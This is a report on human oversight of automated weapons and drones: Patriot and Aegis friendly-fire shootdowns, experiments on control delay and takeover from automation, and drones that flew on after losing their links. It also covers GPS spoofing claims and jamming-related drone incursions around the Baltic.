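Hawley accepts that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a person to direct each step, and that a large salvo could overwhelm operators who tried. He also warns against operators distrusting the automation and interfering too much. US policy makes an allowance for human-supervised systems that defend against such attacks.

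Patriot's record against missiles in 2003 supports this defence. According to the Defense Science Board, batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, and eight engagements were successes and one a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or killed anyone in the coalition. The task force noted that the missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, which made them easier targets in some respects.

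After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, because the time available is often too short, and writes that it effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one.

The need for speed justifies automatic fire only if the target really is a missile, and in both shootdowns the system mistook an aircraft for one. The argument from speed is weak for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew may have had a minute to decide and the criteria for classifying a target as a missile were needlessly broad. It is stronger for the F/A-18, because the Patriot crews believed they faced a ballistic missile, and pausing to check whether a track is false would also delay the response to a real missile.

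The most promising remedies therefore work before the final minute. The British board's reviewing officer recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that Tornado cockpits warn of every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board task force called for safe return corridors for aircraft. None of these measures slows the response to a real missile. The task force also wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's major actions, which is harder to do without slowing the response.

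### Changes and later evidence

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the Patriot system can be wrong, adding oversight of firing decisions, and training crews to question the software's classifications. As of 2017, the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot launches. In *Controlling armed robots*, a letter to a military magazine, Hawley wrote that the Army was slowly backing away from the fully automatic mode. But training had not become substantially longer, and crews still moved on before they were truly proficient.

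The Army also developed new software, PDB-6, and tested a larger battalion-level coordination centre that might take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's van. The centre was meant to give decision-makers a better picture of the airspace, if it could do so quickly enough. In the 2006 trial, Hawley and his colleagues again saw simulated friendly-fire incidents, along with dropped tracks and lost network connections like those of 2003. He thought the test unit was so poorly trained that the results might not be valid.

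The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found in its 2007 report that PDB-6 increased some operators' workload and required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2014 DOT&E wrote that training was still inadequate for complex engagements, that there was no money to fix it, and that managers had accepted the risk to the test assessment. It criticized training again in 2017, although Patriot had hit all five targets in that year's main test. It also noted that three earlier software tests had shown the same weakness. The reports show that the training problem lasted at least a decade, but they don't measure how often crews in the field make such mistakes.

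Communications and identification failed again on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Both airmen ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser narrowly missed another F/A-18.

According to the Navy investigation quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been "noticeably degraded" on the cruiser for weeks. The ship's IFF system had also failed intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group had left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed.

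The captain decided to fire, so the launch was not automatic. The investigators held that the decision was wrong given all the information available. They found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the combat centre team could not restore it. The ship had operated with its strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit and no orders followed in the next few minutes.

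The case resembles the 2003 Tornado shootdown more than the F/A-18 shootdown that year. A crew under missile attack lacked a reliable shared picture and a working IFF system, and fired on an aircraft coming in to land. The case is weaker evidence about automation, although the Navy found faults in Aegis, the automated system that controls the ship's weapons. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists only human and organisational causes in its short summary: too little training together, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. But a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem extended well beyond cruisers, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shootdown.

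## Experiments on delayed control and on taking over from automation

Accident reports can show how long a crew had to react, but not how much better the crew would have done with a faster link or a clearer warning. Experimenters can test this by repeating a task under different delays. A handover over a radio link is delayed both by the link's latency and by the time people need to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, but most experiments measure only one of these delays.

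### Move and wait

Research on communication delay in remote control began with mechanical arms. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, asked people to grasp a small block with a remote gripper that responded up to 3.2 seconds late. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reported that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, making a short movement and stopping to see its result before making the next one.

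This strategy makes it fairly predictable how much time a delay adds. In simplified form, the completion time is T = T₀ + N(r + d), where T₀ is the completion time without a delay, N is the number of waits, r is the operator's reaction time and d is the delay. Suppose a task takes 10 seconds without a delay and needs four waits. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a delay of 2.1 seconds, it takes 10 + 4 × 2.3, or about 19 seconds.

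In a later simulation of work in space, people switched from continuous control to move-and-wait once the delay reached about a quarter of a second. They took longer as the delay grew, but were just as accurate.

Waiting works only if the machine can stay in place. A mechanical arm can, and so can a drone that is able to hold a hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying. At 25 metres a second, it flies 7.5 metres before a correction takes effect with a 0.3-second delay, and 37.5 metres with a 1.5-second satellite delay. The operator's reaction time adds to both distances.

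### When continuous steering starts to suffer

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, looked for the delay at which people start to steer noticeably worse. They asked ten volunteers, with an average age of 23, to drive a simulated robot along a set route with a joystick, as quickly and accurately as possible. After practising without a delay, each volunteer drove the route with 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 milliseconds of delay added between the joystick and the robot. The researchers measured the robot's average speed and its average sideways distance from the ideal path, and recorded the drivers' brain activity through scalp electrodes.

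Longer delays made the drivers slower and less accurate. After allowing for consistent differences between drivers, delay explained about 67 per cent of the remaining variation in speed and 81 per cent of that in path error (η² of 0.67 and 0.81). In comparisons of each delay with the next longer one, the first statistically significant loss of both speed and accuracy came between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain signals associated with mental workload changed earlier, between 100 and 200 milliseconds. The drivers may already have been working harder to compensate for the delay before it affected their driving.

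The threshold is uncertain. With only ten drivers, the test could easily have missed a small loss at 100 or 200 milliseconds. The researchers do not report randomising the order of the delays, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Speed may well have kept falling beyond 400 milliseconds, although the researchers suggest that drivers stop adjusting it there because the drop between 400 and 500 was not significant. The best estimate of that drop is about 60 per cent of the drop between 200 and 300, and the confidence intervals for the two overlap for most of their length. The researchers also propose a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds for safe designs, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that performance had already suffered at 300.

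*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) found a limit in a similar range without human drivers, using 180 simulated runs of lane-keeping software that steered by a delayed camera picture. The software abruptly lost stability once the picture was between 150 and 225 milliseconds late, and sooner if its commands were also late. Human driving probably degrades more gradually because people can slow down, as Chen and Wang's drivers did, whereas simple steering software applies the same rule regardless of the delay.

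By these figures, the remotely driven car in Luxembourg looks marginal even on a healthy network. Its command delay (306 milliseconds) and video delay (193 milliseconds) were both at or near the level where problems appeared in these tests.

### A task that tolerated more delay

One of the most thorough recent tests of remote control over a bad connection used a surgical robot. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians and eight engineering students to steer a thin guidewire through a transparent model of the arteries leading to the head. The operators watched through a camera while software degraded the connection in 15 ways. Each person made two attempts of up to 150 seconds under each condition, for a total of 480 attempts across all participants.

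| Connection | Successes out of 32 | Mean time (seconds) | Errors per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: 15 ms delay, 0.01% of data lost | 30 | 63.5 | 0.56 |
| Delay raised to 300 ms each way | 30 | 73.0 | 0.84 |
| Data loss raised to 5% | 28 | 77.7 | 1.19 |
| Satellite-like: 250 ms delay, 1% loss, more variation and half the bandwidth | 25 | 94.3 | 1.91 |

The mean times count each failure as 150 seconds. Even with a delay of 300 milliseconds each way, or about 600 round trip, as many attempts succeeded as on the good connection, and the extra 9.5 seconds was not statistically significant. Chen, Fischer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on steering wires into the arteries of the heart, which also found no significant change in completion time with up to a second of added delay.

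This is probably because a guidewire stays put when the operator stops pushing, so move-and-wait still works. A latency limit measured on one machine therefore may not hold for another, because the limit depends on how far the machine travels during the delay and how much room it has for error.

### Varying delay and missing data

An operator can learn to steer 0.3 seconds ahead if the delay is always 0.3 seconds. But on a real link, the delay varies from moment to moment (jitter), and some data never arrive.

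The evidence is mixed on whether a varying delay is harder to handle than a fixed one. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier research in which operators tolerated small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. But *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Systems* (2025), which tested remote control of a large machine, found bigger errors and longer completion times with a fixed delay than with a randomly varying one. The choice of delays may explain part of the difference, since a delay that varies up to some maximum is shorter on average than one fixed at that maximum. In the guidewire test, raising the jitter from 1 to 80 milliseconds around a 200-millisecond delay made no significant difference to completion time.

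Missing data did more harm in that test than delay alone. With 5 per cent of data packets lost, 28 of 32 attempts still succeeded, but the error rate doubled and all eight clinicians rated the connection unacceptable. Early experiments with mechanical arms had suggested that an intermittent picture did little harm, though an operator can hold an arm still until the next picture arrives.

One network fault can also cause another. When Chen and Fischer's team cut the bandwidth from 40 to 30 megabits a second, the share of video data lost rose from 0.01 to 4.47 per cent, although the loss setting was unchanged. The video stream alone needed about 30 megabits a second, so data queued and overflowed. The video also arrived 87 milliseconds late, while commands took only 17. At 25 megabits the picture froze, and the researchers dropped the condition because nobody could finish the task. A partly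 jammed link may well resemble these conditions more than a steady delay, in which case tests with constant delays are somewhat optimistic.

Operators also notice a poor picture more readily than a late one. In the guidewire test, their median confidence stayed at 6 out of 7 with delays of 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds, but fell to 3 when 3 per cent or more of the data went missing. Across conditions, confidence correlated more strongly with perceived picture quality (an average rank correlation of 0.72 for clinicians and 0.74 for students) than with perceived delay (0.52 and 0.42). If operators have to decide when to stop steering by hand, a sharp but delayed picture could leave them overconfident. This is one reason some designs let software measure the link and switch control accordingly.

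### Out of the loop

By 1967, the researchers who had described move-and-wait were recommending that the operator start short automatic programs at the far end and supervise them, rather than direct every movement. This reduces the number of waits, but an operator who is monitoring automation is slow to take back control.

Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem and usually explain it as a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A drone pilot who has lost this awareness may see the airspeed falling without recognising that there is ice on the wings or expecting a stall.

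In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions from stored rules, and then had the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People who had kept some control over the task lost less awareness than those who had handed it over entirely. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause of this loss was the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it, so a better alarm would not be enough to solve the problem.

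Which tasks are automated also affects how well people take over. In Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people carried out a simulated control task with different divisions of labour between person and computer. While the automation worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well.

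Endsley applied this to drones at a 2018 National Academies workshop. She said decades of research had shown that operators become less aware and less able to take over as designers add automation and make it more reliable.

Some researchers doubt how far such results apply to real work. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, reported that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, human-factors models had been of little use in predicting performance. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025), a field study, found few differences in drone pilots' situation awareness as the aircraft became more autonomous. The study observed certified pilots on scheduled flights in upstate New York, a more realistic setting than a student laboratory. But the sample was very small and the pilots were similar, so the result is weak evidence of what would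 happen to a larger group in an emergency.

The objection is fair about the size of the effect. Nobody can use a figure from Endsley's experiments to predict how many seconds a Reaper crew will lose. The direction of the effect is better supported, because Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants and Hawley in Patriot batteries.

### How long a takeover takes

Researchers have studied takeovers by drone operators much less than takeovers by drivers. Grindley, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the human factors challenge of handover between levels of automation*, read 188 publications in full and included 52 in their review. They reached that number only by drawing on crewed flight, healthcare, shipping, robotics and air traffic control as well as drones. They concluded that the literature was still small and that the benefits of possible remedies for drone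 operations needed more study.

For cars, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) found that average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The range is more informative than the average because it includes both drivers facing an imminent collision and drivers with no particular reason to hurry. Drivers can also feel the vehicle move, which remote operators cannot.

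Drivers can touch the controls before they understand the situation, so a short takeover time does not necessarily mean a good takeover. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) separated drivers' immediate responses, such as looking up or switching mode, from their slower, deliberate ones. Drivers with better situation awareness had faster immediate responses. Deliberate responses depended more on spare mental capacity and came later in drivers who had less of it.

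Gundappa and colleagues describe two driving experiments that illustrate the difference. In one, drivers grasped the wheel about equally fast whether they had four or six seconds before the car entered fog, which suggests that they grabbed it before assessing anything. In the other, drivers with five seconds to take over reacted faster than drivers with seven, but then drove worse. In an extreme case, the Nogales pilot had control of the aircraft as soon as he switched consoles, but two minutes later he still did not know that the engine had stopped.

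Gundappa's team also tested their own takeover request on simulated drones. They recruited 400 people online and did not require flying experience. Each participant watched ten short flights in which a drone flew itself for 20 to 30 seconds, ran into trouble and requested help. The video stopped when the request ended, and the participant chose from six options, such as climbing, turning left or landing immediately.

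| Takeover request | Correct choices, all scenarios |
|---|---|
| Beeps only | 48.7% |
| Beep and highlighted readings | 51.3% |
| Beep, highlighted readings and spoken sentence | 57.3% |

Participants took about 3 seconds to choose in all three conditions. But timing started only after the ten-second request had finished, so they decided about 13 seconds after the first beep. An aircraft flying at 25 metres a second covers 325 metres in that time, compared with 7.5 metres during a 0.3-second link delay. Even with the best message, more than four in ten choices were wrong.

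The error rate is not a reliable estimate for professional pilots, because the participants were mostly untrained, they chose from a menu instead of flying, and the researchers deliberately made the scenarios difficult. The comparison between messages is more useful than the absolute figures. It suggests that, when a drone is not about to hit something, a few hundred milliseconds of extra link delay may matter less than whether the operator understands what is wrong.

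### Which aids helped

The spoken explanation raised accuracy by nearly nine percentage points over beeps alone. Gundappa and colleagues report a larger gain, from 48.7 to 67.6 per cent, but only after excluding seven of the twenty scenarios. They excluded two because the landing options were unclear. In the other five, the drone had a damaged camera or propeller and an obstacle in its path, and many participants chose to land even though an icon showed that landing was impossible.

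The researchers were testing whether the message drew attention to the danger. It often did in those five scenarios, so excluding them made sense for that purpose. For someone relying on the operator, though, a wrong decision is still a failure even if the operator noticed the problem, so the smaller gain is the fairer measure. The system could also be improved by highlighting information that helps the operator choose a response. In the excluded scenarios, it highlighted what had gone wrong but not whether landing was possible, because that reading had not triggered the request. Several participants said they would have liked a hint about the solution.

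Cutting the message from a 3.2-second sentence to 2.1 seconds of fragments ("Strong wind! High altitude!") did not make people respond faster, and they chose slightly less accurately, though the difference was not significant. Highlighting each reading only when the voice mentioned it did not help either.

Experienced drone pilots also mentioned display indications more often than any other factor when describing interventions in automated flight. In *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots, five from the Royal Air Force and four from commercial operators, who had flown medium or large drones for an average of 527 hours. Each described one occasion when the pilot had intervened in automated flight and another when the system had called for intervention.

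In three of the nine interventions that pilots started themselves, they were responding to a failure the system had not yet reported. A takeover message can't help with a fault the software has not found, so pilots still need access to the underlying readings. The interviews covered only events that ended without a crash, so they are better evidence about successful interventions than about what goes wrong in failed ones.

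To compensate for delay on the link, designers have tried predictive displays, which take the vehicle's last known state, apply the commands already sent, and draw where the vehicle should be now. The operator can then steer by the prediction without waiting for the video. In principle, this works well if the vehicle behaves as modeled, but the prediction will not reflect a gust of wind or a person stepping into the road until the delayed video arrives.

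Most experiments have tested such compensation under regular delays. *A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* (2023) compared direct control with two path-prediction methods at five delays between 200 and 1,000 milliseconds. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) had people drive over a real wireless network, where commands took about 100 milliseconds and the return signal about 300. It then added more delay to the commands, but left the effects of lost data to future work. Lost data would be a severe test because every prediction starts from the last reliable information about the vehicle.

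Simpler feedback can also help. In the simulation of work in space, a cue confirming that the machine had received a command was useful at longer delays. *Brain Functional Connectivity under Teleoperation Latency* (2023) gave operators immediate touch feedback when they acted, although the picture was delayed. Their performance was statistically indistinguishable from performance without a delay.

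However, the touch feedback also led many operators to underestimate the delay, and one judged a 750-millisecond visual delay to be 100 milliseconds. This hardly matters when placing objects in a laboratory, but an operator who has to decide whether a link is still good enough for manual control needs a separate indication of the true delay.

Accident investigators often recommend training, but the evidence on it is fairly thin. Practice does make people faster. The operator in *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Systems* cut the time for a complex task by about a third after two trial runs. Chen, Fischer and colleagues had three people use a second surgical robot under six conditions in a fixed order. They were slowest in the first condition, when they controlled the robot locally, and faster later even with a round-trip delay of about 0.9 seconds, so practice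 may have masked the effect of the delay. Both studies concern getting used to a machine, and they provide little evidence about whether a pilot trained a year ago would cope with an unexpected takeover.

### Takeovers under jamming

None of these experiments involved jamming or spoofing. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) said that even the effect of ordinary network faults on operators' control accuracy was unexplored, which made safe limits difficult to set. The guidewire test has since provided some figures, but for a machine that can stop safely almost anywhere.

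Jamming would probably make a takeover harder. The guidewire operators could get used to the network settings, which stayed the same throughout each attempt, whereas jamming may get worse during a flight. An operator might also receive only half of a spoken explanation, or only the beep. Spoofing would make a predictive display calculate from a false position.

A useful next experiment would give trained pilots a long, uneventful flight and then break up the video just as the takeover request arrives. The uneventful period is important because Gundappa's participants waited no more than half a minute for a request they knew was coming, and they had nothing else to do.

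## Drones that flew on after losing their links

In the takeover experiments, operators always had a connection they could use to take control. When a drone loses its link, nobody can take control, and the aircraft follows the instructions its designers and crew gave it beforehand. These instructions usually keep it safe until contact returns. When they fail, a drone weighing several tonnes may fly on towards a city or a foreign border.

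### Hold, return, land or continue

Large military drones that lose their link usually circle first and return later. Popular Science's *Air Force Shoots Down Runaway Drone Over Afghanistan* (2009) describes Predator pilots constantly updating a pattern for the aircraft to circle in if contact drops. If the link is not restored soon enough, the aircraft flies home.

The manufacturer determines which fallbacks are available. The crew supplies details such as the route and altitude before take-off, and has to keep them current during the flight. Each fallback rests on assumptions that nobody can correct once the link has gone:

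| Fallback | Navigation | Fuel | Airspace and ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Can circle without knowing its position, but drifts with the wind | Uses up the fuel for the trip home | Other traffic must stay clear |
| Return | Needs its position and a valid route | Needs enough for the whole trip | Route must avoid high ground, traffic and borders |
| Land or crash at once | Needs little beyond its height above the ground | Needs very little | Ground below must be empty |
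| Continue | Needs its position for the rest of the mission | Needs enough to finish | Permission to fly there must still apply |

A drone that loses its link circles first because most outages are short. The Washington Post's *War zones*, a year-long investigation of US military drone accidents, found that they usually last a few seconds and do no harm. But a drone two hours from base with six hours of fuel can circle for at most four hours, and for less if it will face a headwind on the way back.

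A drone can be programmed to crash at once when it loses its links instead of flying home. Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009) describes a Predator near Balad, Iraq, that lost all communications because of an electrical fault. Its software then shut down the engine, as programmed. The Air Force lost a $4.5 million aircraft, but the crash hurt no one and damaged nothing else, so the fallback worked as a safety measure.

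Continuing the flight after losing the link can suit a survey drone on an approved route, and some strike drones are designed to continue an attack. But a lost-link routine cannot fix a mechanical failure. At Nogales, the Predator B started its lost-link route with a stopped engine and could only glide.

### Four runaway aircraft

Between 2009 and 2024, four drones went out of control, and their owners had to shoot them down or scramble to recover them.

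| Aircraft | After control failed | Time out of control | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper, Afghanistan, 13 September 2009 | Held a course towards the border | No figure announced | US fighter hit the engine, then the operator steered it into a mountain |
| MQ-8B Fire Scout, Maryland, 2 August 2010 | Software abandoned the return routine | About 20 minutes | Crew regained control from another station |
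| Bayraktar TB2, Kyiv, 4 May 2023 | Flew over the city centre, for reasons not made public | No figure announced; firing lasted 15 to 20 minutes | Ukrainian air defences shot it down |
| S-70 Okhotnik, eastern Ukraine, 5 October 2024 | Flew west over the front line | No figure announced | A Russian fighter apparently shot it down |

The Reaper was on a combat mission when its crew lost control of it. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, so it was neither holding nor returning to base. The Air Force told Harwood that it did not know why (*USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*). A spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said the order to shoot it down came only "after exhausting all options".

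Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), drawing on a New York Times report about leaked Pentagon documents, describes an odder ending than the official statement suggested: an F-15E's missile knocked out the Reaper's engine, but the operator regained control at the last minute and deliberately flew the aircraft into a remote mountainside. If that is accurate, the Air Force destroyed the engine of a drone that was about to become controllable again. But the commanders had no way of knowing this, and they had to act before the drone reached the border with Tajikistan. They also had no gentler option, since drones of that time had no remote self-destruct. The crew could normally wipe the aircraft's data remotely, but that command also needed a link.

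The Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, is the only one of the four drones whose fault has been publicly explained. Its operators lost contact about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that the software should have returned it to base, but it flew north-west instead. It covered 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said it was about 40 miles from the city.

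The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), citing Aviation Week, reports that a command apparently arrived just as the lost-link routine was about to begin. The helicopter dropped the routine and continued on its course. The software seems to have treated one command as proof that the operator was back, which is an easy mistake to build into a system that switches between modes. A timer that restarted after that command would have triggered the routine again when no more commands arrived.

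The recovery went well because the Fire Scout's transponder signalled the loss of communications, the Navy kept the FAA informed, and a second ground station could reach the aircraft. The Nogales crew had none of these advantages.

Much less is known about the loss of a Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish-made drone that Ukraine's air force was flying near Kyiv. Ukrainska Pravda's *Bayraktar drone out of control was shot down over Kyiv* (2023) quotes the air force as saying that it lost control of the drone at around 20:00 during a scheduled flight, and that mobile fire groups destroyed it to prevent "undesirable consequences". The War Zone's *Ukrainian TB2 Shot Down Over Kyiv By Friendly Forces* mentions a suspected technical malfunction. The air force didn't specify whether the radio link, the flight controls or something else failed, so the case is weak evidence about lost-link routines.

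A runaway drone is hard for people on the ground to identify. Saudi Gazette's *Ukraine shoots down own drone over central Kyiv* (2023) reports that the president's chief of staff first described the Ukrainian drone as an enemy aircraft. Russia had been attacking the city, and a friendly drone flying unexpectedly towards the president's office looked much like a hostile one.

Video showed a second aircraft pursuing an S-70 Okhotnik, a Russian stealth drone weighing more than 20 tonnes, before the drone came down near Kostyantynivka. BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* says the pursuer was apparently a Su-57 fighter, although Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, could not confirm the type from the footage. The shootdown is much better established than the reason for it. Euromaidan Press' *UK intel* reports the UK Ministry of Defence's assessment that Russia had probably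 lost control of the drone and destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. Analysts suggested Ukrainian jamming as a possible cause, but neither Russia nor Ukraine had officially commented when the BBC reported the case.

### How often fallbacks fail

These four cases attracted attention because they were unusual. The Washington Post examined 418 major US military drone crashes that occurred between September 2001 and the end of 2013, and in more than a quarter of them the aircraft had lost its links around the time of the crash.

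In some of the quarter of crashes that involved a lost link, the accident probably cut the link rather than resulting from its loss, because a sharp bank or a rapid descent can break a satellite connection. The count also leaves out every flight on which a drone lost contact, circled for a minute and carried on. Some pilots told investigators that they were so used to dropouts that they only became nervous after several minutes.

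One accident came fairly close to a controlled comparison. On 21 July 2008, a ground station controlling three Predators over Afghanistan lost electrical power. When power returned several minutes later, the pilots regained control of two aircraft, which were circling as programmed. The third had disappeared. Three aircraft are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the accident shows that a fallback that works on one drone may not work on another, even when the same event triggers both.

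Investigators often cannot find out why a drone disappeared after losing its link. Air Combat Command reported that a Predator lost its return link over a combat zone in May 2009 and never came back to base. Searchers found neither the aircraft nor a crash site. After another Predator vanished on 4 September 2017, U.S. Air Force investigators concluded only that the crew had lost the link and failed to restore it "for unknown reasons". The data that might explain such a failure would normally reach the ground over the link, so the ground record stops just as the drone's fallback procedure begins.

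Occasionally a lost drone is found far from where it disappeared. An Army Shadow surveillance drone disappeared in Arizona in January 2017 and was found about 600 miles away in Colorado. It must have climbed above 12,000 feet to clear several mountain ranges, according to Vanian (2017). The Army gave no explanation, but the newspaper Stars and Stripes speculated that the drone's emergency system had failed.

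### Deliberate attacks on the fallback

An enemy who knows what a drone does when it loses its link might cut the link on purpose. Iran claimed to have done this in December 2011, when it captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy surveillance drone that the CIA was operating.

An anonymous Iranian engineer made the claim in an interview with the Christian Science Monitor. According to Silicon UK's summary, Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications to force it onto autopilot, then spoofed its satellite navigation so that it landed in Iran as though it had reached its base in Afghanistan. In this account, the fallback to autopilot made the capture possible.

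A senior US official told Fox News that Iran's claim to have hijacked the drone was "ludicrous", and Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, also doubted it. But WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*, from a University of Texas research group, notes that neither the CIA nor the Defense Department had explained how Iran got the drone intact.

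The technical objections to Iran's account are more useful than the denials. Iran would first have had to find a stealth aircraft, which specialists quoted in the Iran Times thought very unlikely. One called it "almost like science fiction", but accepted that jamming the drone would be comparatively easy once Iran had detected it. Military satellite-navigation receivers can also use encrypted signals, which are much harder to fake than civilian ones. Any false position would have had to stay convincing until the drone landed.

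WIRED's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) described the alleged hack as far harder than Iran had implied, but not implausible. Experts cited in Owano's *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer* (2011) took a similar view and were not confident that it had happened. Each step is possible, but Iran's account requires all of them to have succeeded. An intact aircraft would be consistent with either that account or a malfunction followed by a gentle descent. Jamming may well have contributed, but the controlled landing is the least convincing part of the claim.

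Six months later, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin showed that spoofing a drone was at least possible. They worried about the civilian drones that Congress wanted in US airspace by 2015, because these relied heavily on unencrypted satellite navigation. The Department of Homeland Security invited them to attempt a demonstration at White Sands, New Mexico, according to the university's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012).

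Marine Corps Times' *School 'Spoofs' Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012) reports that on 19 June 2012 the team diverted a small drone helicopter from about a kilometre away with equipment that cost less than $1,000. According to the aviation news service AIN (2012), the false signals indicated that the helicopter was climbing rapidly above its assigned altitude, so its autopilot descended steeply until a manual override stopped it 10 feet above the ground.

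The autopilot was working as designed when it corrected an altitude error that did not exist, and a person who knew the true situation had to intervene. A drone that loses its link also loses this protection. The trial did not show that anyone could capture a military drone that uses encrypted signals, or one whose position the attacker does not know, so it does little to settle the argument about the RQ-170.

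### Stray drones around the Baltic

The most extensive recent evidence on disrupted navigation comes from Ukraine's long-range attacks on north-western Russia. In August 2025 a drone crashed in Tartu County, Estonia. The head of Estonia's security service said it was probably a Ukrainian drone that Russian jamming and other electronic measures had diverted from targets inside Russia (The War Zone, *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War*, 2025).

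In March 2026 a drone crashed in Lithuania. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), an analysis from the Polish research institute OSW, attributes the crash to probable Russian interference during an attack on the oil terminal at Primorsk. Two days later, one drone crashed in Latvia and another hit a power station chimney in Estonia without interrupting the electricity supply.

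Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) lists further incidents that spring, including two crashes in Finland on 29 March, for which Ukraine apologised. On 7 May a drone struck an empty oil tank at Rezekne, nearly 50 kilometres inside Latvia. The defence minister resigned three days later over the failure to stop it, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards.

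By 2 December, Estonia alone had counted 39 incursions on 12 days, and six drones had fallen on its territory. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) attributes these figures to the defence minister, Martin Herem, who said thousands of drones had attacked nearby Russian targets in the same period. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most about 2 per cent crossed into Estonia. Most of those stayed only a few minutes.

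Officials have named causes with more certainty than the evidence for individual drones supports. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had deliberately diverted the Rezekne drones from their targets. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes the incursions as mainly a side effect of jamming and spoofing, which Russia relies on heavily because it has too few conventional air defences for the number of drones. Herem was more cautious, listing human or technical errors in setting routes, electronic interference and physical damage as possible causes. The drone that entered Estonia on 11 November, after crossing Lithuania and Latvia, still had no confirmed explanation.

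That night was one of the wider incidents. Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, counted at least four drones in the airspace of the Baltic states. Interference is still the most likely explanation for many of the incursions, since so many happened near heavily defended Russian ports. But nobody has shown publicly how many resulted from jamming, spoofing or badly planned routes.

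It is also unclear whether these drones had lost a link to an operator. A long-range drone can follow a route loaded before launch, without anyone steering it. The incursions are therefore better evidence about navigation than about lost links, although no one can correct a drone's errors whether it is following a preloaded route or has lost its link.

When a drone loses its link and flies on into another country, that country has to stop it. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on a training flight shot down a drone over Estonia with one missile. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) reports heavy Russian jamming and spoofing at the time, and visual identification of the drone before the jet fired. In August a NATO fighter shot down another drone over eastern Latvia, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO fighter, one drone, one district* (2026).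 On 1 September a drone heading for the Estonian city of Narva turned back to Russia before crossing the border, according to Myronyshena's *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (2026).

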